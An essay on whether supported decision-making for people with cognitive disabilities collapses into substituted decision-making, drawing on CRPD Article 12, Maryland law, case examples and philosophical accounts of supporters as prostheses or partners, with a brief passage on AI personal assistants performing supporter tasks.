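# Whether the line between supporting and substituting a decision collapses

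## What it means to support a decision and to substitute one

In supported decision-making, a person keeps the authority to decide and gets help using it. In substituted decision-making, someone else holds that authority and decides in the person's place. Both arrangements exist mainly for adults who find some decisions hard because of an intellectual disability, dementia, a brain injury or mental illness. The substitute is typically a court-appointed guardian, and the supporter is typically a relative or friend the person chooses.

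One family in Maryland has sought both to support a son's decisions and to make decisions for him. William Pughsley, born in 1987, has an intellectual disability and a speech impairment. In 2006 a court made his parents guardians of his person, with power to make personal decisions for him. In 2023 they petitioned for control of his property too, and for permission to help him vote. William testified that he wanted to vote. The judge had told his parents that they could not help him answer, and when the lawyer asked him to name a Republican who might be running for president, William said Biden. The judge granted the guardianship of property but refused the request about voting, because William had not shown a basic understanding of the political process.

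In June 2025 Judge Beachley, writing for the Appellate Court of Maryland in *In the Matter of William Pughsley*, held that the trial judge had invented that test. Maryland disqualifies a voter under guardianship only if a court finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that the person cannot communicate a desire to take part in voting, "with or without accommodations". The appellate court also held that the trial judge was wrong to refuse William help in communicating, and it sent the case back for a new decision.

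Parents may make decisions about their son's money as his guardians but only help him with his ballot. Their signature on a bank form binds him whether or not he agrees, but they may not cast his vote for him.

The difference matters because many other rights depend on the authority to decide. *General comment No. 1* (2014), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, is the main official statement of the case for support. It links losing this authority to losing the rights to vote, marry, raise a family, consent to medical treatment and live at liberty. The Committee adds that directors of institutions commonly hold their residents' legal powers.

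Support can also leave a person in danger. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book that defends substitution as a last resort, includes the case of Jess, a woman of 76 with advanced dementia who has always favoured her son over her other children. He keeps her behind a locked door in the laundry under the house. She does not object, and the police find her malnourished. If the law takes account only of what Jess wants and whom she trusts, it may leave her there.

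### Article 12 and the two kinds of capacity

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006, and it came into force in May 2008. The first of Article 12's five paragraphs affirms that people with disabilities are persons before the law everywhere. The second recognizes that they have "legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The third requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity. The fourth requires safeguards so that any measure respects the person's "rights, will and preferences", is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts as short a time as possible and undergoes regular independent review. The fifth covers property, credit and control of one's own finances.

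Legal capacity is a status that the Committee divides into standing, which is the ability to hold rights, and agency, which is the power to exercise those rights in ways the law will recognise. If a country lets a woman with a disability own a house but will not recognise her sale of it, she has standing but not agency.

Mental capacity is skill in making decisions. It varies between people and, within one person, with the setting. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* (De Sabbata, 2020) describes people with dementia who could express a wish as soon as someone moved them to a quieter room or explained the choice in simpler words.

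Most legal systems make legal capacity depend on mental capacity, which they test in three ways. A status test is based on the person's diagnosis. An outcome test is based on the person's choice, with a bad choice taken as proof of incapacity. A functional test is based on the person's decision-making skills. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, for example, the person must be able to understand, retain, and use or weigh the relevant information, and communicate a decision. The Committee rejects all three tests. It argues that even the functional test is in practice applied only to disabled people, and that it presumes an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works. The Committee therefore holds that someone who struggles with a decision should get help with it and keep the power to make it.

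Many lawyers and psychiatrists disagree. Among the critics De Sabbata reviews, members of the Essex Autonomy Project argue that a functional test does not discriminate, because it treats people differently in proportion to a real difference in ability. Others point to patients in a coma, who cannot exercise legal capacity no matter how much help they get.

The treaty does not settle the matter, because Article 12 never mentions substituted decision-making. *Article 12 CRPD* (Series and Nilsson, 2018) traces this omission to the negotiations, in which a coalition of disability organisations wanted to abolish guardianship and many governments wanted to keep it for exceptional cases. Both sides could read the final wording as supporting their position. On ratifying, eight states, including Canada and Australia, declared that they took the article to allow guardianship or some other form of substitution.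 When Series and Nilsson wrote, no state had abolished substitution entirely. The Committee still opposes it, and in 2025 pressed Finland, Canada and the European Union to replace it with support (International Disability Alliance, *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2025).

### How the Committee defines the two arrangements

Since the Committee wants states to abolish substitution, it had to define it. A regime counts as substituted decision-making if it has any one of these marks:

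- the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision;
- someone other than the person can appoint the substitute, and can do so against the person's will;
- the substitute decides by what he or she believes to be in the person's objective "best interests", and not by the person's own will and preferences.

Any one of the three marks is enough because of a correction to the 2014 text, which had joined them with "and". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed this to "or". Under the first wording, a guardian who faithfully followed the ward's wishes would have fallen outside the definition because the third mark was missing. Under the second, that guardian is still a substitute, because the ward has lost the legal power to decide. William Pughsley's lawyer consented on his behalf to his parents'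 control of his property, but the arrangement still falls within the definition if a court could have imposed it over his objection.

The Committee's list of requirements for support is longer, and much of it is about access. Support must be free or nearly so, and open to people with very high needs and to people whose way of communicating only a few others understand. Access should not depend on the result of a mental capacity test.

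Other items on the list directly concern who decides. All support, "including more intensive forms", must be based on the person's will and preferences. The person may refuse support and may change or end the relationship at any time. Third parties need a way to check a supporter's identity and to challenge a supporter who seems not to be following the person's wishes. The person must also be protected from undue influence, which the Committee recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in the relationship. This protection must still allow the person to take risks and make mistakes.

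### Three standards for choosing when the person's wishes are unclear

Who has the authority to make a choice is a separate question from what the choice should be based on. When a person cannot say what they want, someone still has to work out what to do, and law and medical ethics offer three standards for doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the two older standards for substitute decisions. Under substituted judgment, the substitute should choose what the patient would have chosen if able. Under best interests, the substitute should choose what is best for the patient, which courts have traditionally taken to mean what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort, freedom from pain and recovery. The orthodox order is to follow a written advance directive if there is one, then use substituted judgment, and turn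 to best interests when too little is known of the patient's values or the patient has never been competent.

The third standard, from the Committee, is the "best interpretation of will and preferences", which must replace best interests where significant efforts have failed to establish what a person wants. It applies to all adults, including those who have never been legally competent. Supporters base this interpretation on the person's behaviour, past statements and circumstances.

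The three can diverge for a single patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who prized her intellect, thought life with dementia degrading, and may have put in writing that she did not want her life prolonged in that state. She now has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and likes gardening and listening to music. Suppose she did sign such a directive, she catches pneumonia, and hospitals terrify her.

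A substitute who applies substituted judgment finds the directive and declines treatment. A substitute who applies a generic best-interests standard sends her to hospital, where she is most likely to recover. A supporter who seeks the best interpretation may give most weight to her pleasure in the garden and her fear of the ward, and ask the doctor to treat her at home with tablets, even though this is somewhat less safe than hospital.

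Either standard could lead to a different answer. Best interests has become a more personal standard in England. *Freedom isn't free* (2026) explains that the Mental Capacity Act brings in the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so an English decision-maker might well keep her at home too. Best interpretation could also support following the directive. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, reports a proposal by the psychiatrist George Szmukler to separate a person's "will" (deeply held and fairly stable values) from the "preferences" they express at the moment. On that view, the directive might be her will and the gardening only a preference. Writers also disagree about whether "best" refers to how accurate the interpretation is or how the supporter reaches it.

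### What supporters do

Most supporters deal with people who can say a good deal about what they want, and their work is more ordinary. By late 2024 eighteen American states and the District of Columbia had passed statutes on it. Maryland's is typical. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 529* (2022), the House version of the state's Supported Decision-Making Act, an adult may authorise a supporter to help with:

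- gathering information;
- understanding and interpreting it;
- weighing options and alternatives;
- understanding the consequences of deciding or not deciding;
- taking part in conversations with third parties, if the adult explicitly authorises it;
- carrying out a decision, through support and advocacy.

The Act defines support as help in making, communicating or "effectuating" the adult's own decisions, so it includes speaking for someone. For example, the judge at William Pughsley's hearing had barred his parents from helping him. But the judge could not make out one of his answers and asked his mother what he had said. She repeated the word, and the hearing went on with her version.

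Maryland law presumes that every adult is capable of making a supported decision-making agreement. The agreement must be in writing, with witnessed signatures, and must record how the adult selected the supporter. The adult can revoke it at any time, orally or by any other clear expression of intent. A supporter must follow the adult's will and preference, whether or not the supporter considers them reasonable. The supporter may not coerce or unduly influence the adult, or make decisions on the adult's behalf.

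That last rule is easy to apply to some of the tasks. For example, a sister who fetches three leaflets about flats has not chosen a flat. The rule is harder to apply to interpreting information and weighing options, since few people can explain the drawbacks of a choice without giving some more weight than others. The Act permits weighing options but not making the decision, and its list of tasks does not mark where one becomes the other.

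### The question, and why AI assistants raise it

The negotiators of the convention ran into the same difficulty late in their talks. According to Series and Nilsson, the disability organisations told the drafting committee that support could range "from zero to 100 per cent". The chairman asked whether 100 per cent support amounted to substitution. The organisations' representative answered that the aim was to avoid legitimising guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would become 99 per cent, then 98, and so on. This answer offers a hope that the need will shrink, but leaves open who is deciding while the person needs 100 per cent support.

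When a supporter gathers the facts, explains them, frames the options and interprets the person's wishes, is the decision still the person's own? If it is, what makes it so?

Until recently the question concerned a fairly small number of people and those close to them. It now concerns almost anyone, because AI assistants perform most of the tasks on Maryland's list. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026, and CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that they could schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, OpenAI promises assistants that "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help "before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a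 refund request once the user approves. In another, a dot watches the listings for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences.

*Transforming Perceptions* (2025) proposes generative AI as a "cognitive partner" for people with cognitive disabilities, whom the convention covers. The AI would help them budget, find their way around a city, read other people's body language and make decisions.

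The refund requires approval, so the dot seems to be supporting the decision. The apartment search is less clear. The user picks from flats the software has selected based on its estimate of the user's preferences, and may never learn which ones it left out.

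## The argument that heavy support becomes deciding

Whoever draws up the shortlist in an apartment search has already made much of the choice by the time the user sees the list, and critics suspect that much supported decision-making works the same way. A study paper for the Law Commission of Ontario notes a continuing concern that day-to-day decisions in supported arrangements are in practice substituted decisions. According to the more general collapse argument, once support becomes intensive, nobody can tell it apart from substitution.

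A guardian is at least accountable to a court. If a supporter can have the same control without court oversight, replacing guardians with supporters could leave people with less protection and no more freedom.

The argument starts from three features of support: it comes in degrees, it involves framing, and it often requires interpretation.

1. Help with a decision runs from giving facts through simplifying, selecting, ordering and recommending to stating the person's wish. Each kind of help goes only a little further than the one before, and there is no obvious place to stop.
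2. Every way of presenting options favours some of them, so a supporter who presents them tilts the outcome.
3. Where a person's wishes are unclear, the supporter who reads them supplies part of their content.
4. The heavier the support, the more of the decision comes from the supporter in these ways.
5. Whoever supplies most of a decision's content is the one who makes it.
6. Therefore a supporter who gives heavy support makes the decision, and no observer can say where helping stopped.

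The conclusion combines a claim about who decides with a claim about what an observer can detect, and one can be true when the other is false. A woman's decision might be entirely her own and still look, to her doctor, just like one her husband had talked her into.

### Jane, John and the drug

In *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy*, the bioethicists Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2022) tell a story in which it is hard to say who decided. They defend supported decision-making for people whose abilities change over time, and were replying to commentators on an earlier article.

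Jane has moderate symptoms of dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease, and her husband John is her supporter. Her doctor tells her about a new drug, aducanumab, while John takes notes. It may improve her daily functioning, but it requires a monthly drip, could cause swelling or tiny bleeds in her brain, and is expensive. Jane and John discuss it repeatedly over the next week, and John phones the doctor twice with questions. Their daughter Eleanor, who heard about the controversy over the drug in a law course, joins the discussion. At the next appointment, the doctor asks Jane whether she wants the drug. She glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths, "It's OK." Jane says that she and her family have decided together to decline.

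Peterson and colleagues use the story to argue against Appelbaum and Trachsel, two commentators who think the doctrine of informed consent can accommodate supported decision-making unchanged. In that doctrine's model, one competent, informed patient chooses voluntarily, by her own values, at one moment. Peterson and colleagues reply that this model may be enough for a legal analysis of Jane's refusal, but that it leaves out the week of conversation that led to her decision.

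They do not conclude that John decided, but they leave open who first leaned towards refusing and what Jane would have said if John had stayed in the waiting room. His nod may have reassured a nervous Jane that she was free to speak, or it may have reminded her of the answer the two of them had settled on.

### Adding to John's help

Suppose John does no more than take notes and read them back at breakfast, and Jane then declines. Jane decided.

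Now suppose John simplifies the doctor's explanation. He tells Jane that the treatment means a drip every month, might help her get through the day, might make her brain bleed, and costs a lot. He has left out that the bleeds are tiny, and Jane is responding to his wording and not the doctor's. Most people would still say that she decided. Simplifying is also standard practice. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 36 documents that give clear advice to supporters and others, and 30 of them recommended putting information in a form the person can use.

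Jane could also wait six months, or ask for a second opinion. Suppose John thinks that four options would confuse her and mentions only yes and no. Jane then chooses between two options that John selected. Craigie and colleagues cite research by Harding and Taşcıoğlu in which care professionals in England and Wales described narrowing down choices as one of their main ways of supporting everyday decisions. This does little harm when a carer holds up two jumpers from a full wardrobe, but it matters more if John leaves out waiting and Jane would have chosen it.

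Suppose next that John starts every conversation with the risk of bleeding and ends with the cost, and by the end of the week Jane is against the drug. Or suppose he tells her that he would turn it down, and she does so because she has trusted him for forty years. People start to disagree here about whether John is supporting Jane's decision or making it for her. But taking advice is an ordinary way to decide, and an open recommendation gives Jane something to argue with, which the order of John's topics does not.

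Finally, suppose John tells the doctor at the clinic that Jane does not want the drug. If she told him so that morning and sits beside him nodding, he is her spokesman. If she has never said it, and he has inferred it from the way she flinches at blood tests, the doctor hears the same words, but they come from John. If Jane has said yes and John says no, he has overruled her, which nobody would call support.

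As the argument predicts, the person deciding does change somewhere along the scale, but not in proportion to the amount of help. A husband who speaks for his wife at the clinic appears to do a great deal, yet he adds nothing to the decision if he is repeating her. If he leaves out an option, he may have settled the matter while appearing to do very little. The scale in the first premise mixes how much a supporter does with how far the supporter determines the result, so a high position on it cannot by itself show that the supporter decided.

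### Why John cannot present the drug neutrally

Even if John reads Jane the doctor's exact words to avoid influencing her, he passes on the doctor's framing, which put the benefit before the burdens. If he puts the burdens first, he favours refusal. If he gives both equal time, he treats a possible improvement and a possible bleed as equally important, which is itself a judgement. Experiments have measured how much wording changes people's choices, but the second premise requires only that no wording is neutral, which seems right.

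The step from influencing a decision to making it is weaker. If Jane has dreaded hospitals all her life, she will refuse the drug no matter how John orders his description of it. Framing most affects people who have no firm view, or who cannot keep one in mind while they listen. Dementia can put Jane in that position on some days and not on others.

John's purpose also matters. He may mention the bleeding first because it frightened him. Or he may have already decided that she should refuse, and mention it first because he knows what she will say. Then he is using her answer to carry out his own choice. The doctor sees only a glance and a nod, and cannot tell which motive John has. Written guidance does little to prepare supporters for this problem. Only three of the 36 English documents warned that other people may undermine a person's decision-making, for example through coercion or undue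 influence.

### When the supporter has to guess

Kristina Chew writes about her son Charlie, who is autistic and speaks very little, "knowing that I may be very wrong about what he experiences". McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, use her account to explain why interpretation is risky. Chew may misread Charlie's evaluative perspective, meaning his stable likes, attachments and aims, or take a gesture as a message when he did not intend one. He may be unable to tell her when she is wrong. She worries most about the temptation to replace his view with her own.

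Anyone who speaks for someone else may misread them. Charlie's position is special because the person being spoken for may be unable to correct the mistake. If John misreports Jane, she can interrupt him only if she can still follow the conversation. Otherwise, whatever he has added goes uncorrected.

Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, gives examples of how much a supporter can add. A mother says that her son, who has a profound cognitive disability, does not want a feeding tube because he loves food, although staff where he lives regularly call an ambulance because he is choking. Another parent refuses a COVID vaccination for her son because, she says, he does not believe in vaccination. The love of food, at least, is real evidence about the young man. But Barclay points out that plenty of people who love food and hate needles would reconsider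 if their health depended on it. The mother had to infer a refusal of the tube from her son's pleasure in eating, without any help from him.

Barclay accepts that attentive people can often learn from gestures and sounds what a person likes to eat, which music they enjoy and which care workers they are comfortable with. If Jane pulls her arm away whenever a nurse brings out a needle, John can say that she does not want the drip today. Anyone in the room could check that claim, but nobody could check a claim that she would not think a slightly better year worth twelve infusions. The third premise is therefore strong for complicated medical and financial choices but weak for simple ones such as what to eat for lunch.

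*Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* defends the UN Committee's "best interpretation" standard as very different from best interests, but acknowledges debate over whether it is substitution under another name. The two standards can lead to different choices, but they do not change who makes the final decision. The mother who refuses the tube might sincerely apply either standard, and she makes the decision in both cases.

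### Francis's challenge

In *Supported Decisions as the Patient's Own?*, a commentary on an article by Peterson and his co-authors, Francis (2021) says the "thorniest challenge" for supported decision-making is determining whether a decision is really the supported person's or conceals paternalism or a conflict of interest. She thinks the danger grows as a person's abilities decline.

An outsider may have little reason to look closely. Francis notes that all but one of the American statutes recognising support agreements protected health care providers who relied on an agreement in good faith and did not know it was invalid. With such an agreement on file, Jane's doctor could accept the nod without asking anything further.

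Francis also questions the use of a "life vision", a broad set of goals that guides a person's daily decisions, because it may reflect what the supporters want the person to be instead of the person's own goals. Peterson and colleagues take the point seriously and cite research on people with intellectual disabilities which found that families may construct these visions largely by themselves. They answer that Alzheimer's disease is different. Jane formed her goals over decades before she became ill, so John acts as the steward of her life vision and does not have to construct one for her.

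They then qualify this answer. Carers and clinicians often speak of a "then self" from before the dementia and a "now self" who lives with it, and it is unclear which self the life vision belongs to. They conclude that Francis's questions need more work.

That concession seems right, because stewardship itself requires John to choose. Suppose that for forty years Jane accepted every treatment a doctor offered, but she now cries at the sight of a needle. John can urge her to accept treatment because she always did, or help her refuse because it now distresses her. He has to pick one, and he could defend either as faithful to Jane.

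Francis proposes that people who expect to lose capacity should write substantive guidance for their supporters in advance. This would make it much easier to detect when support has become deciding. If Jane had written that she would put up with almost anything to go on recognising her daughter, the doctor could ask John how refusing the drug fitted with that. But Jane could not have written about a drug that did not yet exist, so John would still have to interpret her general words.

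An explicit agreement between Jane and John would help in a similar way. Peterson and colleagues consider such an agreement essential and compare it to a promise. Jane might have asked John to take notes and explain things, but to keep his own opinion to himself unless she wanted it. He would then know when he had overstepped, and she might too. But no one else would be at breakfast to see whether he kept to the agreement. Peterson and colleagues also concede that there is not yet enough evidence to say that formal legal agreements make benefits more likely.

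Francis's challenge helps the collapse argument less than it may appear to. Paternalism is concealed when the supporter makes a decision that looks like the person's own. Francis therefore assumes that support and substitution differ, and asks how anyone could tell which has happened.

### What a continuum proves

The first premise resembles an old puzzle about heaps. If you take sand from a heap one grain at a time, removing any single grain doesn't seem to turn the heap into something else, yet eventually there is no heap. This doesn't mean that heaps do not exist. In the same way, John reading out his notes is plainly different from John refusing a drug that Jane has asked for, even if nobody can say which step between them changed who makes the decision.

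In *Evaluating Tradeoffs between Autonomy and Wellbeing in Supported Decision Making*, Veit, Earp and colleagues (2021) argue that autonomy comes in degrees, but they still think some cases are clear. Something like guardianship may suit a permanently unresponsive patient, they say, and others may have to stop a "punch-drunk" boxer from fighting again. For the cases in between, they offer no general rule and advise only judging each one separately and being open about the tradeoffs.

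Bigby and others go further in a report for an Australian Royal Commission. According to Craigie and colleagues, their definition places support and substitution on one spectrum and counts some substitute decisions as supported, as long as the person's stated or perceived will and preferences stay at the centre. People they consulted had said that interpreting the preferences of someone with a severe cognitive impairment did not fit neatly into either category.

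The spectrum view describes the hard cases accurately, but it draws the line by whose wishes guide the choice rather than by who holds the authority to make it. A guardian who faithfully follows the ward's wishes is a substitute decision-maker under the UN Committee's corrected definition, but might count as a supporter on the spectrum view. Someone who adopts this view accepts part of the collapse argument's conclusion but considers that part harmless.

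Barclay keeps the focus on authority, using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob needs a feeding tube but refuses it, and nobody doubts his capacity to decide. His surgeon weighs the risk that he will die against the distress of forcing the tube on him, then announces that she has decided not to insert it, because he does not want it. Bob may well answer that it was never her decision. His refusal should work like an order, which removes her other reasons from consideration instead of outweighing them. Groll calls a will with this force "structurally decisive". Carl also refuses the tube, but he lacks the capacity to decide. The surgeon weighs his refusal along with his health and gives the refusal more weight. Carl does not get a tube either, but his will is only "substantively decisive", because it is the strongest reason in a decision that the surgeon makes, whereas Bob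 makes his own.

According to Barclay, a supporter treats the person's will as structurally decisive. To apply this to John, we can ask what he would have done if Jane had surprised him at the clinic by saying yes. Jane was the decision-maker if he would have gone home and booked the infusions, however much he had explained to her. But if he would have booked them only after satisfying himself that they were good for her, he was the decision-maker, even when she got her way.

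A case Barclay knew personally shows that very heavy support need not turn into substitution. Rose, a fifty-year-old woman with a cognitive disability, had a blood cancer and was terrified of doctors. Many people close to her explained the illness, the treatment and what would happen without it. She kept refusing treatment, and told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she left the house. Her carers concluded that she had received extensive support and that they must respect her decision. She died of the untreated cancer.

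Barclay thinks the carers failed to value Rose's life properly. A surrogate might also have let Rose refuse treatment, but only after considering how having it or going without it would affect her. So Barclay and the carers could have agreed on the outcome and still disagreed about who should have chosen it. That disagreement would make no sense if heavy support and substitution were the same thing.

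The distinction handles gradation well, but it helps less with framing, since John might spend a week leading Jane to the answer he wants and still be ready to obey whatever answer she gives. It helps least with interpretation because, as Barclay says, nobody can treat a person's will as decisive without good reason to think they know what it is. Supporters often have to guess the most about people with the highest needs, whom the UN Committee is especially anxious to include.

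### If every decision is supported

Everyone depends on others, which can also count against the collapse argument. Enck (2021), in *Healthcare Decisions Are Always Supported Decisions*, makes the claim in the title. Peterson and colleagues credit Enck with the related point that a supported decision can take days or weeks and be spread over several people. Under relational theories of autonomy, self-government in general also depends on others. People work out what they want with and through them, and this dependence is a normal part of deciding.

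Patients seem to agree. *Centering Care as Normal and Valuable*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, cites studies in which many patients preferred to decide with their doctors or to let the doctor direct the decision, and often considered their caregivers' views.

If Jane had no dementia, she might still talk to John for a week, glance at him in the consulting room, see him nod, and say that the family has decided against the drug. Nobody would suggest that John had acted as her guardian. The fifth premise is that influence over the content of a decision is enough to make someone the decision-maker. If that were true, almost every married patient would have a substitute decision-maker. The premise is therefore false as it stands, and dependence alone cannot show substitution.

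A defender of the argument can fall back on the narrower claim that we should worry about dependence the person cannot check or correct. Without dementia, Jane can remember what the doctor said, look the drug up, ring a friend and notice that her husband keeps returning to the bleeding. If she has dementia, she may have forgotten the doctor's account by Thursday and have only John's. This is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on a diagnosis. It applies to anyone who learns about their options from a single source and has no way to notice what that source left out.

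The relational reply also has a difficulty. Jane said that she and her family had decided together, and Peterson and colleagues take that description seriously. But Craigie and colleagues separate support from shared decision-making, in which two parties decide jointly, because in support the decision-maker is distinct from the helper. While Jane and John agree, the distinction makes little practical difference. But if she wants the drug and he does not, he may hold out only if the decision is joint, since a supporter has to give way.

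## The supporter as an extension of the person or as a partner

A supporter's duty to give way applies only at the end of the week, and John may have done much of Jane's thinking before then. Philosophers have proposed two ways he could do this without becoming the one who decides. He could be an extension of Jane, who carries out her thinking and adds nothing of his own. Or he could be a partner, who argues and makes suggestions but has no power to settle the matter on any basis other than what she cares about.

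### The mental prosthesis

The idea of the supporter as an extension comes from Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, who later worried about concealed paternalism. In *Thinking about the Good* (2009), Silvers and Francis criticised liberal political theory for assuming that people must work out by themselves what makes their lives good. Liberals tolerate very different answers to that question, and Silvers and Francis wanted them also to tolerate different ways of reaching an answer, including relying heavily on somebody else.

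They compare the supporter, whom they call a trustee, to an artificial leg. The leg does part of the work of walking, but the person is still the one who walks. In the same way, they argue, a trustee can "execute part or all of a subject's own thinking process" without passing off the trustee's ideas as the subject's. They mean "all" literally, and their account includes people who express so little that others cannot be sure they use concepts.

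If this works, the fourth premise of the collapse argument is false. That premise holds that heavier support means more of the decision comes from the supporter. But a perfect prosthesis could do nearly all of the reasoning without supplying any of the decision's content.

Silvers and Francis place strict limits on the trustee to make this possible. The trustee should simulate the thinking the person cannot do, not replace it with a different ability. They compare this to sprinting, where they defend a ban on wheeled devices because an athlete on wheels is no longer running. The result should also be "stripped of the personality of the trustee", who should have no personal stake in the role. The person must be the "sole inspiration" for the idea of a good life that the trustee puts forward, so that every part of it is particular to her.

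Silvers and Francis want trustees to explore alternatives energetically and to help the person move from an unattainable hope to an attainable one. Suppose a woman wants to live alone by the sea and cannot afford it. Her trustee might find her a shared flat on the coast, or a flat of her own inland. Each would give her part of what she wanted, so the trustee has to judge which part mattered more. McCarthy and Howard argue that duties like these require imagination and judgement, and that telling trustees to become transparent could make them worse at the job.

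The comparison is easier to accept when the help is modest. In *Supported Decision-making* (2021), Francis lists prostheses, guardrails, relationships and social contexts as features of decision-making that people without cognitive disabilities also rely on. Barclay says her examples include text reminders, automatic bill payments and a built-in delay before a large purchase, and objects that these suit people who already want to manage their own money. A reminder to pay the rent doesn't change the tenant's reasons for paying, but a trustee who does all of someone's reasoning about surgery also has to find the reasons.

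### The tailor and the suit

In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan reply that a person needs to do more than inspire the result. The tailor makes the suit, even if it fits the wearer perfectly and every measurement comes from her body. They think that even if she says where it feels tight, her part is too passive to make her a co-creator. They also imagine someone moving a woman's arm in a way she enjoys. That person is helping her to move her arm only if she contributes to the movement, directs it or authorises it. They hold that, in general, what a surrogate does on a person's behalf counts as her own act only if she "guides or endorses it".

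The objection applies to the small group of people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason. Such a person cannot think of herself as existing over time or reason even in simple ways about what to do, so she cannot guide or endorse anything. Wasserman and McMahan do not dispute that assistance can increase the autonomy of many or most people with cognitive limitations. They add that it is easy to underestimate what a particular person could do.

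Wasserman and McMahan mainly argue against a proposal by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to let guardians vote on behalf of citizens who cannot form a view about the candidates. They answer that a vote is a decision based on a judgement. A guardian can vote in such a citizen's interests, but he cannot carry out a decision that she never made. The right to vote also includes the right to vote badly. She might have chosen a charismatic candidate who would harm her, and a guardian with a duty to protect her could not responsibly vote for that candidate in her name. William Pughsley told a judge that he wanted to vote, so this argument gives no reason to refuse him help with his ballot.

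Wasserman and McMahan write that past wishes make the problem "much less acute". If a woman could once reason, and she left instructions or told people how she wanted to live, a surrogate can be said to carry out her will. They mention James Nelson's suggestion that her earlier statements might even be a present part of her "extended mind", a mind partly made up of things outside the head. This would help Jane if her dementia became severe, and it fits Peterson and colleagues' description of John as a steward. It doesn't help a person whose limitation dates from birth. The controversy over facilitated communication, in which a helper assists someone's typing, is about whose beliefs the words express, and this person has no such beliefs to find.

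The tailor analogy is a weaker objection when applied to people outside the small group without self-consciousness or practical reason. A customer who did none of the sewing can still choose the suit, ask for another cloth or send it back, so the decision to buy it is hers. Silvers and Francis want the thinking itself to belong to the person, but supported decision-making requires only that the decision does.

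Wasserman and McMahan say that someone who assessed a surrogate's specific proposals, or suggested changes to them without words, would play a more active part than the wearer of clothes made by a tailor. But that seems no different from the wearer telling the tailor that a sleeve is too tight and expecting him to alter it. A person who could never form a view about where to live might still reject one her supporter had formed, and she would then be guiding the result.

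### A prosthesis with a mind of its own

Barclay doubts that a prosthesis has any useful role. If John only reports that Jane pulls away from needles, calling him a prosthesis adds nothing. If he goes further, he is guessing again, and the label gives nobody a reason to treat his guesses as hers.

A trustee also differs from an artificial leg in having opinions, which the trustee may be unable to tell apart from the subject's. The runner straps on the leg before the race, but a person with a profound disability may have no way to take on or dismiss a trustee. Barclay also warns that if that person later becomes able to speak for herself, she could not coherently complain that an earlier decision was never hers, because under the theory the trustee's reasoning was her own.

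Barclay's main objection is moral. Whenever he can, Ken tells doctors, colleagues and friends what his partner wants. People would take offence on her behalf, both because he invades her privacy and because he behaves as if there were so little in her mind that he could know all of it. Barclay thinks a trustee who claims to carry out all of a disabled person's reasoning expresses the same attitude, towards people whom others already assume to have simple inner lives.

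Steve, for example, is blind and has a profound intellectual disability. Eating is his greatest joy and almost the only thing he takes an active interest in, but he is losing the ability to swallow and often chokes. His doctor says he must have a feeding tube. Nobody knows whether Steve would value a longer life more than food. As his surrogate, Barclay would admit this openly and then try to work out what was best for him from what people do know about his likes and dislikes.

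That is substitution, but at least everyone can see who is deciding. A prosthetic trustee would have to say that the same choice was Steve's. Telling trustees to leave their own personalities out may even make mistakes harder to catch, since a trustee who believes he has done so has no reason to keep looking for his own influence.

### A partner who may not dominate

McCarthy and Howard allow the supporter to bring their own personality to the role. People choose whom to trust partly for their character and history, and Jane may want John's opinion because he has lived with her for forty years. McCarthy and Howard also think that sprinting is the wrong comparison. The ban on wheels keeps a race fair, but Jane isn't competing with anyone when she gets better help with a decision. Silvers and Francis themselves say that everyone develops ideas of a good life by interacting with others, so it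 would be odd to withhold that interaction from the people who need it most.

McCarthy and Howard suggest comparing the supporter to an octopus's arm instead of a running blade. The arm explores with some discretion and sends information back to the brain, which keeps central authority, and the resulting action is still the octopus's. A supporter can likewise bring ideas, disagree and improvise.

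The supporter may not dominate the person. McCarthy and Howard take the idea of domination from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another by having the power to redirect or frustrate decisions that are rightly hers, without responding to her concerns, feelings and values. Having that power is enough, even if it is never used. A husband who always does what his wife wants still dominates her if nobody could stop him from doing otherwise. A husband who argues with his wife for a week but then has to do as she says does not dominate her.

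McCarthy and Howard answer the collapse argument differently. A partner does supply some of the content of the decision, as the fourth premise holds, but they deny the fifth premise, that whoever supplies most of the content makes the decision.

McCarthy and Howard cite *Doe v. District of Columbia*, a 2007 federal appeals court decision, as a warning. The patients had intellectual disabilities and had never had the legal capacity to make medical decisions. The court held that others could decide about their surgery based on a good-faith belief about their best interests. According to McCarthy and Howard, the patients had expressed clear wishes about the surgery, but the court treated those wishes as irrelevant.

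McCarthy and Howard want the process to end in a decision that the patient endorses, and they set five conditions:

1. The supporter can publicly justify the decision in terms of the patient's evaluative perspective.
2. The patient has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority to take part in it.
3. The patient "cannot be interpreted as contesting".
4. The patient has periodic opportunities to affirm that the supporter is the right person for the role.
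5. The patient can refuse a particular supporter without giving reasons.

Conditions 1 to 3 define endorsement. Conditions 4 and 5 keep it possible for the patient as the relationship continues, because trust can break down in ways that outsiders never see.

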